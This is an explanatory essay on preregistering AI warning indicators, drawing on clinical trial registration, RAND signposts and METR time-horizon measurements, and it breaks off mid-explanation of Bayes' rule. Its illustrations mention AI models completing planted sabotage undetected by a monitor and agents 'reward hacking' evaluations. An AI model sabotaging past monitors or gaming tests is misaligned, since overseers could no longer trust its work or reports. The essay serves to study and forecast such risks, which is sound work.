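# Preregistering what an AI warning indicator would show

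## What it means to preregister a warning indicator

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a warning indicator is an observable result that people take as evidence that some capability or danger is nearer or greater than they had assumed. It may be a test score, a laboratory finding or an accident with a system already in use. Preregistering an indicator means recording a prediction about it, and how that prediction will be judged, before anyone knows the result and in a form that lets others verify when it was written. The author states what would count, by when and by whose measurement, and how much the result should change their own beliefs. The practice borrows from clinical trial registration, which became a general duty in the 2000s, and from assumption-based planning, a method the research institute RAND developed for the US Army around 1990.

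Preregistering a warning indicator is useful because a new AI result seldom settles anything between people who already disagreed. Suppose a government institute plants opportunities for sabotage in a software project, has a new AI model work on it while a second system monitors the model, and reports that the model took 12 percent of these opportunities without the monitor noticing. Readers who already feared such models will point to the 12 percent that got through, while readers who didn't will point to the other 88 percent. Both groups may be sincere, but neither wrote down beforehand what figure would change their minds, and they could have made much the same comments if the institute had reported 4 percent or 25 percent.

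### The parts of an entry

The text that the author registers is the entry. Here is an invented one. An analyst gives a probability of 30 percent to the claim that, before the end of 2030, an AI model in commercial use will do serious damage through sabotage that its developer's monitoring missed. In December 2026 she registers this:

- Indicator: the share of planted sabotage tasks that an AI model completes without the monitor noticing.
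- Threshold: 20 percent or more, for any model that the public can use.
- Window: 1 January to 31 December 2027.
- Measurement source: the institute's published reports on version 2 of its test, with the monitor and time limits that version 2 prescribes.
- Intended update: to 50 percent if a model reaches the threshold within the window; to 22 percent if the institute publishes results and no model does.

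The threshold is the value or event that counts as the indicator firing, and the window is the start and end dates between which this must happen. The measurement source is the named body, test version and test conditions whose published result determines whether the indicator fired. The intended update is the new probability the analyst will hold after each possible result. If the institute loses its funding and publishes nothing in 2027, the outcome is void, meaning the window closed without a usable measurement, and the analyst's probability stays at 30 percent.

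Suppose the best score of the year is then reported as 12 percent. Her entry calls for her to go down to 22, even if she finds 12 percent alarming on the day. She can decide that the entry was badly designed and stay where she was, but anyone who reads it can then see that she departed from it and ask why. A deviation is any difference between what the author registered and what they later did or reported.

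A colleague could copy her first four lines and write a different fifth. Perhaps he starts at 5 percent and would move only to 6 if a model reached the threshold, because he thinks the institute's monitor is much weaker than the ones companies use. The two would then know, before any data came in, that they disagree about what the test is evidence of as well as about the size of the risk, and they could usefully discuss monitors for the rest of the year.

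### Clinical trials

Preregistration as a duty comes from medicine, where the problem was unpublished results more than self-deception. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the ones that went well. In its September 2004 statement *Clinical Trial Registration*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors acknowledged that journals contributed to this. Editors, like researchers, were most interested in trials that showed a large effect, less interested in trials where the new treatment did worse than the old, and least interested in inconclusive trials. Results that threatened financial interests were especially likely to stay hidden. Doctors usually change their practice based on many studies taken together, so each missing study distorts the evidence they rely on.

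Published trials had a second fault, which was harder to see. Researchers measure many outcomes in a trial, and they may plan to judge the drug by one but write the article around another that came out better. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004) compared the protocols, the plans written beforehand, with the published articles for 102 trials that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62 percent of the trials, at least one primary outcome (the main measure for judging the treatment) had been changed, added or omitted. In an average trial, half of the measures of benefit and 65 percent of the measures of harm were reported in too little detail to be pooled with other studies. The odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant results on benefit as for non-significant ones, and 4.7 times as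 high for results on harm.

The researchers also asked the trialists directly whether they had unreported outcomes. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, despite clear evidence that they did. This is perhaps the most useful finding here for warning indicators, because it bears on the easier alternative to registration, which is asking people afterwards what they had expected.

Such omissions could harm patients. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a later review, describes the case of the painkiller rofecoxib. Evidence linked it to heart attacks as early as 2000, but the main article on the trial left out the findings on heart safety, and the drug stayed on the market until 2004.

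By 2004, reformers had been asking for compulsory registration for almost twenty years, according to *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*, an editorial responding to the editors' announcement. Congress had already voted in 1997 for a public register of trials that tested experimental drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000, according to its own timeline, *History, Policies, and Laws*, but its coverage was limited. In 2004 the editors added a penalty that researchers cared about. Their eleven member journals would not consider a trial for publication unless its authors had registered it in a public registry at or before the enrolment of the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September of that year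 to register. *Evidence of selective reporting bias in hematology journals* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect.

The editors expected sponsors to object that public registration would cause bureaucratic delay and reveal their research plans to competitors. They answered that greater public confidence in research would make up for these drawbacks. Congress went further in 2007 with a law that extended registration to more types of trial, required sponsors of certain trials to submit summary results, and set fines of up to 10,000 dollars a day. The guide *What is FDAAA* explains that the law gives sponsors until 21 days after the first patient enrols to register, a slightly looser deadline than the journals set. The detailed regulation took effect almost a decade later, in January 2017, according to *FDAAA 801 and the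 Final Rule*.

The editors' 2004 list of items for a trial registration included the treatment and the comparison, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the rules for who may take part, the key dates, the target number of participants, the funder and a contact. In May 2005 they replaced it with twenty fields that advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) had drawn up. WHO's current list has 24. For each primary outcome, the researcher must give a name, a method of measurement and a time. An example is depression, measured on the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after the end of treatment. Anyone drafting an AI entry could start from that example, which already has an indicator, a measuring instrument and a time.

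A registry entry can have every field filled in and still be uninformative. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, which US law required. The editors therefore said they would read the entries themselves and treat uninformative ones as incomplete.

WHO's list has no field for the hypothesis, which the editors had asked for in 2004, or for the planned statistical analysis. Researchers set out the analysis in the protocol, which a registry may link to once there are results. In the register itself, they commit to what they will measure, how and when.

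### Psychology, and a little AI

In psychology, preregistration centres on the analysis. *Preregistration Becoming the Norm in Psychological Science*, from the Association for Psychological Science, traces the theoretical case to a 2012 article on purely confirmatory research by E. J. Wagenmakers and colleagues, and describes how the association's journals had made preregistration part of their publishing process by 2016. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating 100 published studies. Only 36 percent of the repeats gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, and effects were about half the size. In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) retell the episode for people working on AI policy and note that the project's participants put much of the blame on the pressure to publish and the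 rewards for novelty.

*The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) defines preregistration as settling the research questions and the analysis plan before observing the outcomes. Its stated purpose is to separate prediction from "postdiction", which means forming a hypothesis to fit data one has already seen. Postdiction is a respectable way to get ideas, but the data that suggested an idea can't also test it. Hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the result all along, makes this mistake hard to avoid. Each of the two readers of the 12 percent figure has an explanation that fits it and feels that the explanation was a prediction that came true.

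*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a published reply to Nosek and colleagues, separates two things a researcher can preregister. Preregistering a prediction shows how a hypothesis came about and exposes a theory to refutation. Preregistering an analysis plan shows how the researcher produced the evidence and limits the false positives that come from trying many analyses and keeping the best. A researcher can do either without the other. For a warning indicator, the analyst's probabilities are closer to a prediction. Her threshold, window and measurement source serve as an analysis plan, since fixing them in advance stops her from picking the most favorable test or date.

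Preregistration is still rare in AI research. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found no AI publication venue that required it. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but they drew few submissions compared with the main programme. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want preregistration to be mandatory, though they concede that researchers who preregister report more stress and longer projects. Their proposal concerns experiments, so an AI laboratory could preregister every evaluation it ran and still leave readers to decide afterwards whether the scores were alarming.

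Preregistration in general has this gap. Psychologists register a hypothesis and an analysis, and doctors register an outcome such as depression scores at 18 weeks, but neither have to say how confident they are now that the treatment works, or how confident they would be if the scores differed by two points. This is a fairly small problem in medicine, because guideline writers and regulators later weigh many trials together. But people who watch for AI warnings often have one striking result, no settled procedure for weighing it, and a decision to make soon.

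### Signposts

The second source of the practice is military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report, describes work for an Army exercise that looked up to thirty years ahead. The Army usually extended current trends into one most likely future. This worked while the Cold War kept things stable but became a liability when the Soviet empire collapsed. The RAND team proposed starting instead with the assumptions behind the current plan, which planners can know. Dewar's later book of the same title works through the method's five steps using a plan for dinner for two, on Friday, on the patio of a nice restaurant.

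The first step is to identify the assumptions. A plan to eat out on Friday might assume that both people are free, the restaurant has a patio table, the weather will hold, and the car will get them there. Dewar thinks unstated assumptions are the most dangerous. His example is a planner who takes for granted that the guest will love the seafood menu.

In the second step the planner looks for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan, which can differ from being important in the everyday sense. Dewar and colleagues give two examples from the Army's plans. One assumption was that the Army would fight alongside allied forces. The Army had spent a great deal on preparing for that, but its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone on some occasion, so the assumption was not load-bearing.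 The other was that American long-range weapons would be effective, and the whole concept was in serious trouble if they weren't. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it before the planning horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers. The dinner always depends on the guest being free on Friday, but that assumption is very vulnerable for a first date and pretty solid for a spouse's birthday.

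Third, the planner sets signposts, which are events or thresholds that show a vulnerable assumption is failing. Examples are a "no" to the invitation and a forecast on Friday morning of rain that evening.

The fourth step is to plan shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold, such as phoning ahead to reserve the table or taking an unreliable car to the garage. The fifth is to plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking today to borrow a neighbour's car on Friday. Either kind of action can wait if a signpost would give enough warning to carry it out in time. Otherwise, the planner should consider acting now.

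Dewar admits that nobody can count the surprises the method has prevented, and offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume an endless boom. The head of planning agreed that they should think about a downturn, but the market fell before they had properly done so. This anecdote is weak evidence that the method works.

The method does give planners a reason to choose one indicator over another. A company that relies on an automatic monitor to catch sabotage by its AI models is making a load-bearing assumption that the monitor works, and that assumption may well be vulnerable. A test of how often models get past a monitor is therefore more worth watching than a score that is rising quickly but on which no plan depends. Dewar and colleagues also wanted signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, and they told planners to work out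 who should watch for them, since this will often be someone outside the planners' organisation.

But they did not ask planners to say when a signpost should have appeared by, or what its absence would mean. Only the plan as a whole has a time horizon. They mentioned that planners often attach probabilities to possible changes, and suggested using these to trim a list that has grown too long. But they did not ask for the probability that matters here, which is the one the planner will hold once the signpost has appeared.

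Even the threshold can be hard to fix in advance. One assumption behind the Army's plans was that the Army would continue to play a primary role in keeping the world stable, and the team looked for a signpost that the United Nations was taking over that role. They decided that one UN intervention in a brewing conflict would not be clear proof, and that interventions in all of the next seven would not be either. Instead, they would judge collections of instances for and against as these came in. That is reasonable planning, but it is also where two people with different expectations will start to read the same events differently.

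A signpost can also stay private. Dewar and colleagues retell a story about the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from a 1991 book by the strategist Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. A thaw between the Soviet Union and the West could end an informal European agreement that limited the Soviet share of the market to 35 percent, and cheap gas would then pour in. Shell's planners therefore listed people who might lead a Soviet opening. The list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, whom Gorbachev brought to Moscow as his chief economic adviser in 1985. This may have been a remarkable hit, but to judge it, an outsider would want to see the list as it stood beforehand, including any names that came to nothing. Shell had no duty to publish the list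 and had good commercial reasons not to.

### Forecasts and promises

Forecasters already publish dated predictions about AI. A preregistered indicator also states how the forecaster's views would change in response to the result. Suppose two forecasters each give a 25 percent chance that some public model will reach 20 percent on the institute's sabotage test during 2027. Anyone can score these forecasts at the end of the year, because they specify a threshold, a window and a measurement source. But if a model does reach 20 percent, the forecasters may disagree about what that means. One may think the test resembles real use and become much more worried, while the other may think the result shows only that the institute's monitor is poor. Their forecasts allow both reactions, because neither forecaster said in advance how they would update.

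A conditional forecast comes closer to a preregistered indicator. Someone who writes "a 50 percent chance of serious sabotage by 2030 if a model reaches the threshold, 22 percent if none does" has effectively stated how they intend to update. Once the dates, the measurement source and a public timestamp are added, the forecast is a preregistered indicator, even if its author doesn't call it one.

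An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability. Several AI companies have made such promises in their safety policies. A company might promise that if one of its models reaches 20 percent on the sabotage test, it will withhold that model until a stronger monitor can hold the score below 5 percent. The condition could match the analyst's threshold word for word, but it commits the company to an action, while the analyst has committed to changing her estimate. The company can keep its promise in full even if its chief scientist still thinks the test is meaningless, and the analyst can go from 30 percent to 50 without having the power to withhold anything.

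The right threshold for acting may also differ from the right threshold for believing. How strong the evidence must be before a company acts depends on the downsides of acting and on how bad the harm would be. It can make sense to withhold a model over a 5 percent chance of disaster, well before the evidence should persuade most people that disaster is likely, just as it can make sense to insure a house you don't expect to burn down. So an outsider who learns that a company will withhold a model if the indicator reaches 20 percent still knows little about what the company would believe at that point.

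## Writing the threshold, the dates and the measurement source

The analyst in the sabotage example took her indicator ready-made from an institute's test. More often an author starts with a belief and has to find something to watch. Suppose the same analyst also wonders how soon AI will take over AI research. She writes the belief as a claim that will turn out true or false: before the end of 2030, AI agents will carry out most research projects at a leading AI company from start to finish, with no human researcher stepping in. (An agent is an AI model with software around it that lets it run programs, read the results and act on them over many steps.)

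The claim is plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. But the analyst won't know whether she was right until 2030, so she needs an indicator that she can observe much sooner and that is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

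### From the belief to an observable

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, set out a method for finding AI warning indicators. They were dissatisfied with surveys in which experts guess when AI will reach some milestone, because the experts' dates differ widely and the surveys can't show why they disagree or what would change their minds. Projects that track AI progress, meanwhile, collect many indicators without working out which ones matter most.

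Cremer and Whittlestone's method has three steps. First, researchers interview experts to collect milestones on the way to the event they are worried about. Next, they have experts draw a causal map, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block progress to something important. Cremer and Whittlestone call these milestones "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They advise interviewers to stay close to what each expert knows. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into how to reach human-level AI, but can say exactly where today's methods fail, and the interviewer can turn each failure into a milestone.

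They tried the method on interviews with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields. One of the three canaries they found was flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, which they expected to make continual learning possible, among other things. They drew the map themselves, without a panel, and called it far from definitive. They also conceded that a canary might come too late to be useful, because the later milestones could follow very quickly.

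A canary of this kind needs more work before it can serve as an indicator. The map has no threshold for flexible memory, so two people could look at the same model today and disagree about whether it has it. The method helps an author decide what to watch, but she must still find or write a test.

In the analyst's rough view, agents would have to pass two milestones, which are completing long technical work reliably and judging which work is worth doing. Judgement may well be the greater constraint. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The analyst could register "METR's staff find at least one AI-designed evaluation useful" as the threshold, but the result would depend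 on the opinions of a few employees, and METR is not obliged to repeat the exercise in 2027.

She could also use figures from inside a company. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Because these are real research tasks, they bear more directly on her belief than any outside test does. But OpenAI selects the tasks, estimates the success rates and decides whether to publish them. She prefers the time horizon that METR, an outside body, has published since March 2025.

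### What a time horizon measures

METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the idea in 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its running results, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Some tasks have only an estimated time. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the agent's probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent time horizon is defined in the same way and is shorter.

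A two-hour horizon therefore describes how long the task takes a person, and the agent may finish it much faster. A METR (2026) note by one of the measure's authors begins with the mistaken belief that the horizon is the agent's own working time. The two hours are also the time for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, since an experienced employee would often be quicker. The agent does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

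The analyst uses the 80 percent horizon because her belief is about research without anyone stepping in. Suppose a project has five parts, each of which must succeed. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each part would complete 3 percent of such projects (0.5 to the power of 5), while one with an 80 percent chance would complete 33 percent. This assumes the parts succeed or fail independently, which METR's results for GPT-5 give some reason to doubt, but the more reliable agent should still complete more projects. A 99 percent horizon would suit her even better, but METR doesn't report one because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately.

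### Declaring the assumptions

The analyst has now made several assumptions in going from her belief to METR's measure. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to publish such assumptions when they use test results to claim that a model is safe. To support that claim, evaluators usually list the ways a model could do harm, design stand-in tasks for them, and conclude from the model's failure at those tasks that it can't do the harm. The conclusion may be wrong if the evaluators overlooked a danger, if a model could do the dangerous thing without being able to do the stand-in task, or if they didn't get the model's best performance. Predictions about future models need more assumptions, including that some milder ability must appear before the dangerous one, and far enough ahead for evaluators to catch it.

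Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions can't be justified at present. They want outside experts to review the developers' reasons, and regulation that could stop development if the reasons are inadequate. This demanding standard suits their aim of ruling out catastrophe. The analyst is only planning how far to revise a probability, so she can accept a doubtful assumption if she declares it and plans a smaller revision.

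Her most doubtful assumption is that METR's tasks resemble research. METR says its tasks are "cleaner" than real work because each is self-contained and a program can score the result. It also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In OpenAI's October figures, the task length at which its agents succeed half the time is at most about two to four hours. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says, citing a report in The Information, that METR's latest results put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. That is around ten times as long, though the comparison is loose because the agents and tasks differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data like OpenAI's that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, reaching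 the threshold would be weaker evidence of research ability than the number of hours suggests.

She also assumes that long horizons are necessary, but a company could perhaps automate its research by splitting it into thousands of short tasks. Her belief could then come true without the indicator reaching its threshold.

### The threshold

Test results depend partly on chance, and a threshold has to allow for that. Suppose an entry sets the threshold at "at least 5 successes in 10 runs". A model with a true success rate of 30 percent will pass 15 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 50 percent, which is what the rule seems to require, will pass only 62 percent of the time. These figures come from the binomial formula. The probability of exactly k successes in n runs is C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k), where p is the true success rate and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which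 k runs succeed. Adding this up for k from 5 to 10 gives the chance of passing.

More runs help if the author also sets the threshold between the two models' true success rates. With a threshold of 50 successes in 100 runs, the 30 percent model almost never passes, but the 50 percent model passes only 54 percent of the time, because the threshold equals its true success rate. With a threshold of 40, the 30 percent model passes about 2 percent of the time and the 50 percent model about 98 percent.

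A threshold that "any model" can meet is more likely to be met by chance. If a laboratory tests five models that each have a true success rate of 30 percent, the chance that at least one of them gets at least 5 successes in 10 runs is 56 percent. METR's log lists eight models between 3 February and 8 May 2026 alone. An author who writes "any model" should estimate how many models the source will test and raise the threshold or the number of runs accordingly.

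Some tests are too small for any threshold to work, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to identify them in advance. Suppose a model that gives harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and one that does so for 1 in 2,000 is acceptable. In a test of 520 prompts, the dangerous model has a 59 percent chance of giving no harmful answers, and the acceptable one has a 77 percent chance. A clean result is only slightly more probable from the acceptable model, so it is weak evidence that a model is acceptable. For a clean result to be ten times as probable from the acceptable model, the test would need about 4,600 prompts. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 458 prompts would be enough. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent of each other.

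An author can also combine several results into a composite rule. With two separate 10-run tests, each with the threshold of 5 successes, the 30 percent model passes both only 2 percent of the time, but the 50 percent model's chance also falls, to 39 percent. If one pass is enough, the chances are 28 and 86 percent. Requiring both passes therefore reduces false alarms, while accepting either reduces missed warnings. Cremer and Whittlestone lean towards avoiding missed warnings when choosing canaries, since they would rather spend a little too much on monitoring than miss a large change.

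These figures hold only if the two tests err independently. Tests of AI models often don't, because they may share tasks, software and testers. A composite rule is also more likely to end in a void outcome, since either source may stop publishing. The analyst considered requiring both a long time horizon and an AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff find useful, but settled on the time horizon alone. The evaluation result could go in a separate entry.

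She also has to decide how to treat METR's margin of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If an entry had set the threshold at 8 hours without specifying which figure counts, readers could have disagreed about whether the model met it. The analyst chooses the central estimate. Requiring the whole interval to lie above the threshold would be more cautious, but the intervals become very wide when models can do nearly all the tasks, so the best models might never qualify.

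She still has to set the number. Her first draft said 8 hours, a full working day, but by late 2026 a model may already have reached that. METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The working week that Faisal mentions is presumably a 50 percent horizon, METR's usual headline figure. The 80 percent horizon depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the odds go from 4 to 1 (80 percent) to even (50 percent) in two doublings, so the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one. If each doubling divides the odds by only 1.6, it is about an eighth. For a 40-hour working week, the 80 percent horizon would be 10 hours in the first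 case, which is above her original threshold, and 5 hours in the second, which is below it.

She therefore raises the threshold to 40 hours. A model's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon, so a model that reaches about a week at 50 percent should still be well short of a week at 80. The plausible outcomes also fall quite evenly on either side of 40 hours. The account Faisal cites has the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, an 80 percent horizon of 10 hours in November 2026 would reach 40 hours in late June 2027, and one of 5 hours would reach it in October. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, even a horizon that started at 10 hours would not reach 40 until January 2028, so a window that closes at the end of 2027 would distinguish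 between the two trends.

There is a case for a threshold that measures growth, such as "four times the highest value on the day of registration". In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and one plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 40 hours into 17 or 92. An author whose belief is about the pace of progress should probably use a growth threshold. The analyst's belief is about what agents can do unaided, so she keeps the fixed number and bears in mind that it is imprecise.

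### The window

The window's start date excludes results that the analyst knew about when she wrote the entry, but it can still let in results that a few insiders already knew. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026, so people at both organisations may know things about 2027 that the public doesn't. The analyst can at least declare that she has seen no unpublished results.

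She must also say whether the window applies to the date when the developer releases the model, when the testers run the test, or when they publish the result, since these can be months apart. Lee says OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about two months before Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. METR added GPT-5.2 to its results on 4 February 2026. If a window had closed on 31 December 2025, GPT-5.2 would have counted by its release date but not by the date METR published its result.

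The release date is perhaps the best guide to when a capability existed, but an author who uses it must also set a later deadline for the test result, or the entry could stay open for years. The testing date is awkward because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and often has to restart runs or repair tasks. The publication date is the easiest to check, and the analyst chooses it. But a model released in November 2027 may then not count, simply because METR was busy. METR says that it may take some time over a model or skip it, and in mid-August 2026 it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon. The analyst should allow for this delay when estimating how likely the threshold is to be met.

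### The measurement source

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) describes a test score as depending on seven things: the model, the test, its version, how the testers prompt or equip the model, the computing budget they allow, the scorer and the date. The same model may therefore score differently if any of the other six changes. An author who writes only "METR's figure" or "the virology score" leaves several of them unspecified.

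The research organisation SecureBio built a virology test in which AI models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI used an early variant of the test to compare its new model o3 with the older o1. In OpenAI's format, the model had to choose one correct answer from several, and both models scored 59 percent. SecureBio later tested them in the format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. If someone had registered "o3 beats o1" as a warning, the indicator would have fired only in SecureBio's format. Both models would have passed a 50 percent threshold in OpenAI's format, but neither would have in SecureBio's.

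Comparisons with people have the same weakness. When Reed and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts, they warned that the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than the model had. A threshold of "above expert level" should therefore specify which experts, and require the same questions, format and time limit for the experts and the model.

A measurement source can also change versions. In January 2026, METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. But Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both sets and found larger relative differences between them on the new one. A model whose horizon was twice another's on the old set had a horizon about 2.3 times as long on the new set.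 Multiplying all the old values by the same number therefore won't convert them into new ones. Seven models is a very small sample, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 to detect a distortion half that size.

The new set didn't last long either. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called it nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update introduced much longer tasks. These changes matter for forecasts made in METR's units. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50 percent horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Most of that range was beyond what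 the tasks of the time could measure. A result from the November tasks can settle such a forecast only if people accept it as the same measure, which is easier to agree on before they have seen the result.

Even on a single version, published values can change. In early March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). A 20 percent correction would lower a model's horizon from 45 hours to 36. If METR published the first figure in June and the second in July, an entry with a threshold of 40 hours would be met and then not met. The entry's author can use the first published value, which gives a quick answer but may preserve a mistake, or the value that stands on a fixed later date. The analyst chooses the later value because she wants to know what the model can do, and the corrected figure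 is better evidence of that.

She should also say whose scoring counts. METR's reviewers look for "reward hacks", runs in which an agent passed without properly doing the task, and rescore runs where necessary. Other people who reanalyse the published data get different horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, enough to move a model from 32 hours to over 40. An entry that specifies METR's own final values avoids a dispute over which analysis to use, whether or not METR's method is the best one.

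Even careful wording will fail to cover something, so the entry needs a named judge. The judge should have nothing to gain from either answer, agree to the job beforehand, and be someone whose decision the author will accept. People who work for the measurement source or for the companies whose models it tests are a poor choice. Cotra says in her article that she now works at METR, so an entry by her on this measure would particularly need an outside judge.

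### The entry in full

With these choices made, the analyst writes:

- **Belief at stake:** before the end of 2030, AI agents will carry out most research projects at a leading AI company from start to finish, with no human researcher stepping in.
- **Indicator:** the 80 percent time horizon that METR publishes for an AI model, whether or not the public can use the model.
- **Threshold:** 40 hours or more for any one model. METR's central estimate decides, however wide the confidence interval. If METR gives only a minimum, such as "at least 45 hours", the minimum decides.
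- **Window:** METR publishes the value between 1 January and 31 December 2027. The dates of the model's release and of the test don't matter. If METR has already published an 80 percent horizon of 40 hours or more before 1 January, this entry lapses and I will write a new one.
- **Measurement source:** METR's website, with the tasks, software and scoring behind its update of 20 November 2026. If METR corrects a value, the one that stands on 31 January 2028 decides.
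- **Replaced suite:** if METR changes its set of tasks, results from the new set count as long as METR still reports an 80 percent horizon in hours of human work and has measured at least ten models on both sets. If a model has a value from each, the newer set decides. If fewer than ten models overlap, only the old set counts.
- **Void outcome:** the outcome is void if no value meets the threshold and METR has published usable 80 percent horizons for fewer than three models within the window. It is also void if the only values of 40 hours or more are ones that METR itself marks as unreliable.
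- **Judge:** a named statistician who works for neither METR nor an AI company decides any doubtful point by 28 February 2028, using only what METR has published.
- **Assumptions:** METR's tasks are similar enough to research for progress on one to suggest progress on the other; agents need long horizons to do research unaided; METR's testers get close to the best performance out of each model. I have seen no unpublished METR results.

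She leaves a line for the intended update, which takes a separate calculation.

As in the sabotage entry, the first half of the void clause keeps the analyst from becoming less worried because the source stopped publishing. The second half deals with a failure that has already happened once. In May 2026, METR marked all values above 16 hours as unreliable because the best models were too capable for its tasks. If that happened again at 40 hours, reading the missing measurement as a sign of slow progress would be a mistake. But the analyst also doesn't want to count an unreliable value as a hit, since a single lucky run on a few very long tasks could produce one.

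The requirement of ten overlapping models is a compromise. Costa calculates that ten is too few to show precisely how the two sets differ, but METR had 14 overlapping models when it last replaced the whole set, and a stricter rule might leave her with nothing to measure by. Eight or twelve would also have been reasonable. The exact number matters less than the fact that she chose it before METR published any result it could affect.

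## Stating in advance how far belief should move

The analyst's entry on AI research still lacks its intended update. To calculate it, she needs three probabilities: the one she gives her claim now, the probability that a model will reach 40 hours in 2027 if the claim is true, and the probability that one will do so if the claim is false. Bayes' rule uses these to calculate how strongly she should believe the claim after each result.

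She gives F, the claim that AI research will be automated fast, a probability of 30 percent. All her numbers here are illustrative. If F is true, she thinks a model has an 80 percent chance of reaching the threshold within the window. Agents that can run whole research projects by 2030 will probably manage week-long tasks by the end of 2027, but progress could come late, or companies could automate research by splitting it into short tasks. If F is false, she puts the chance at 20 percent, because models could get good at long, well-defined tasks and still lack the judgement that research needs.

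### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a model reaching 40 hours, that is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

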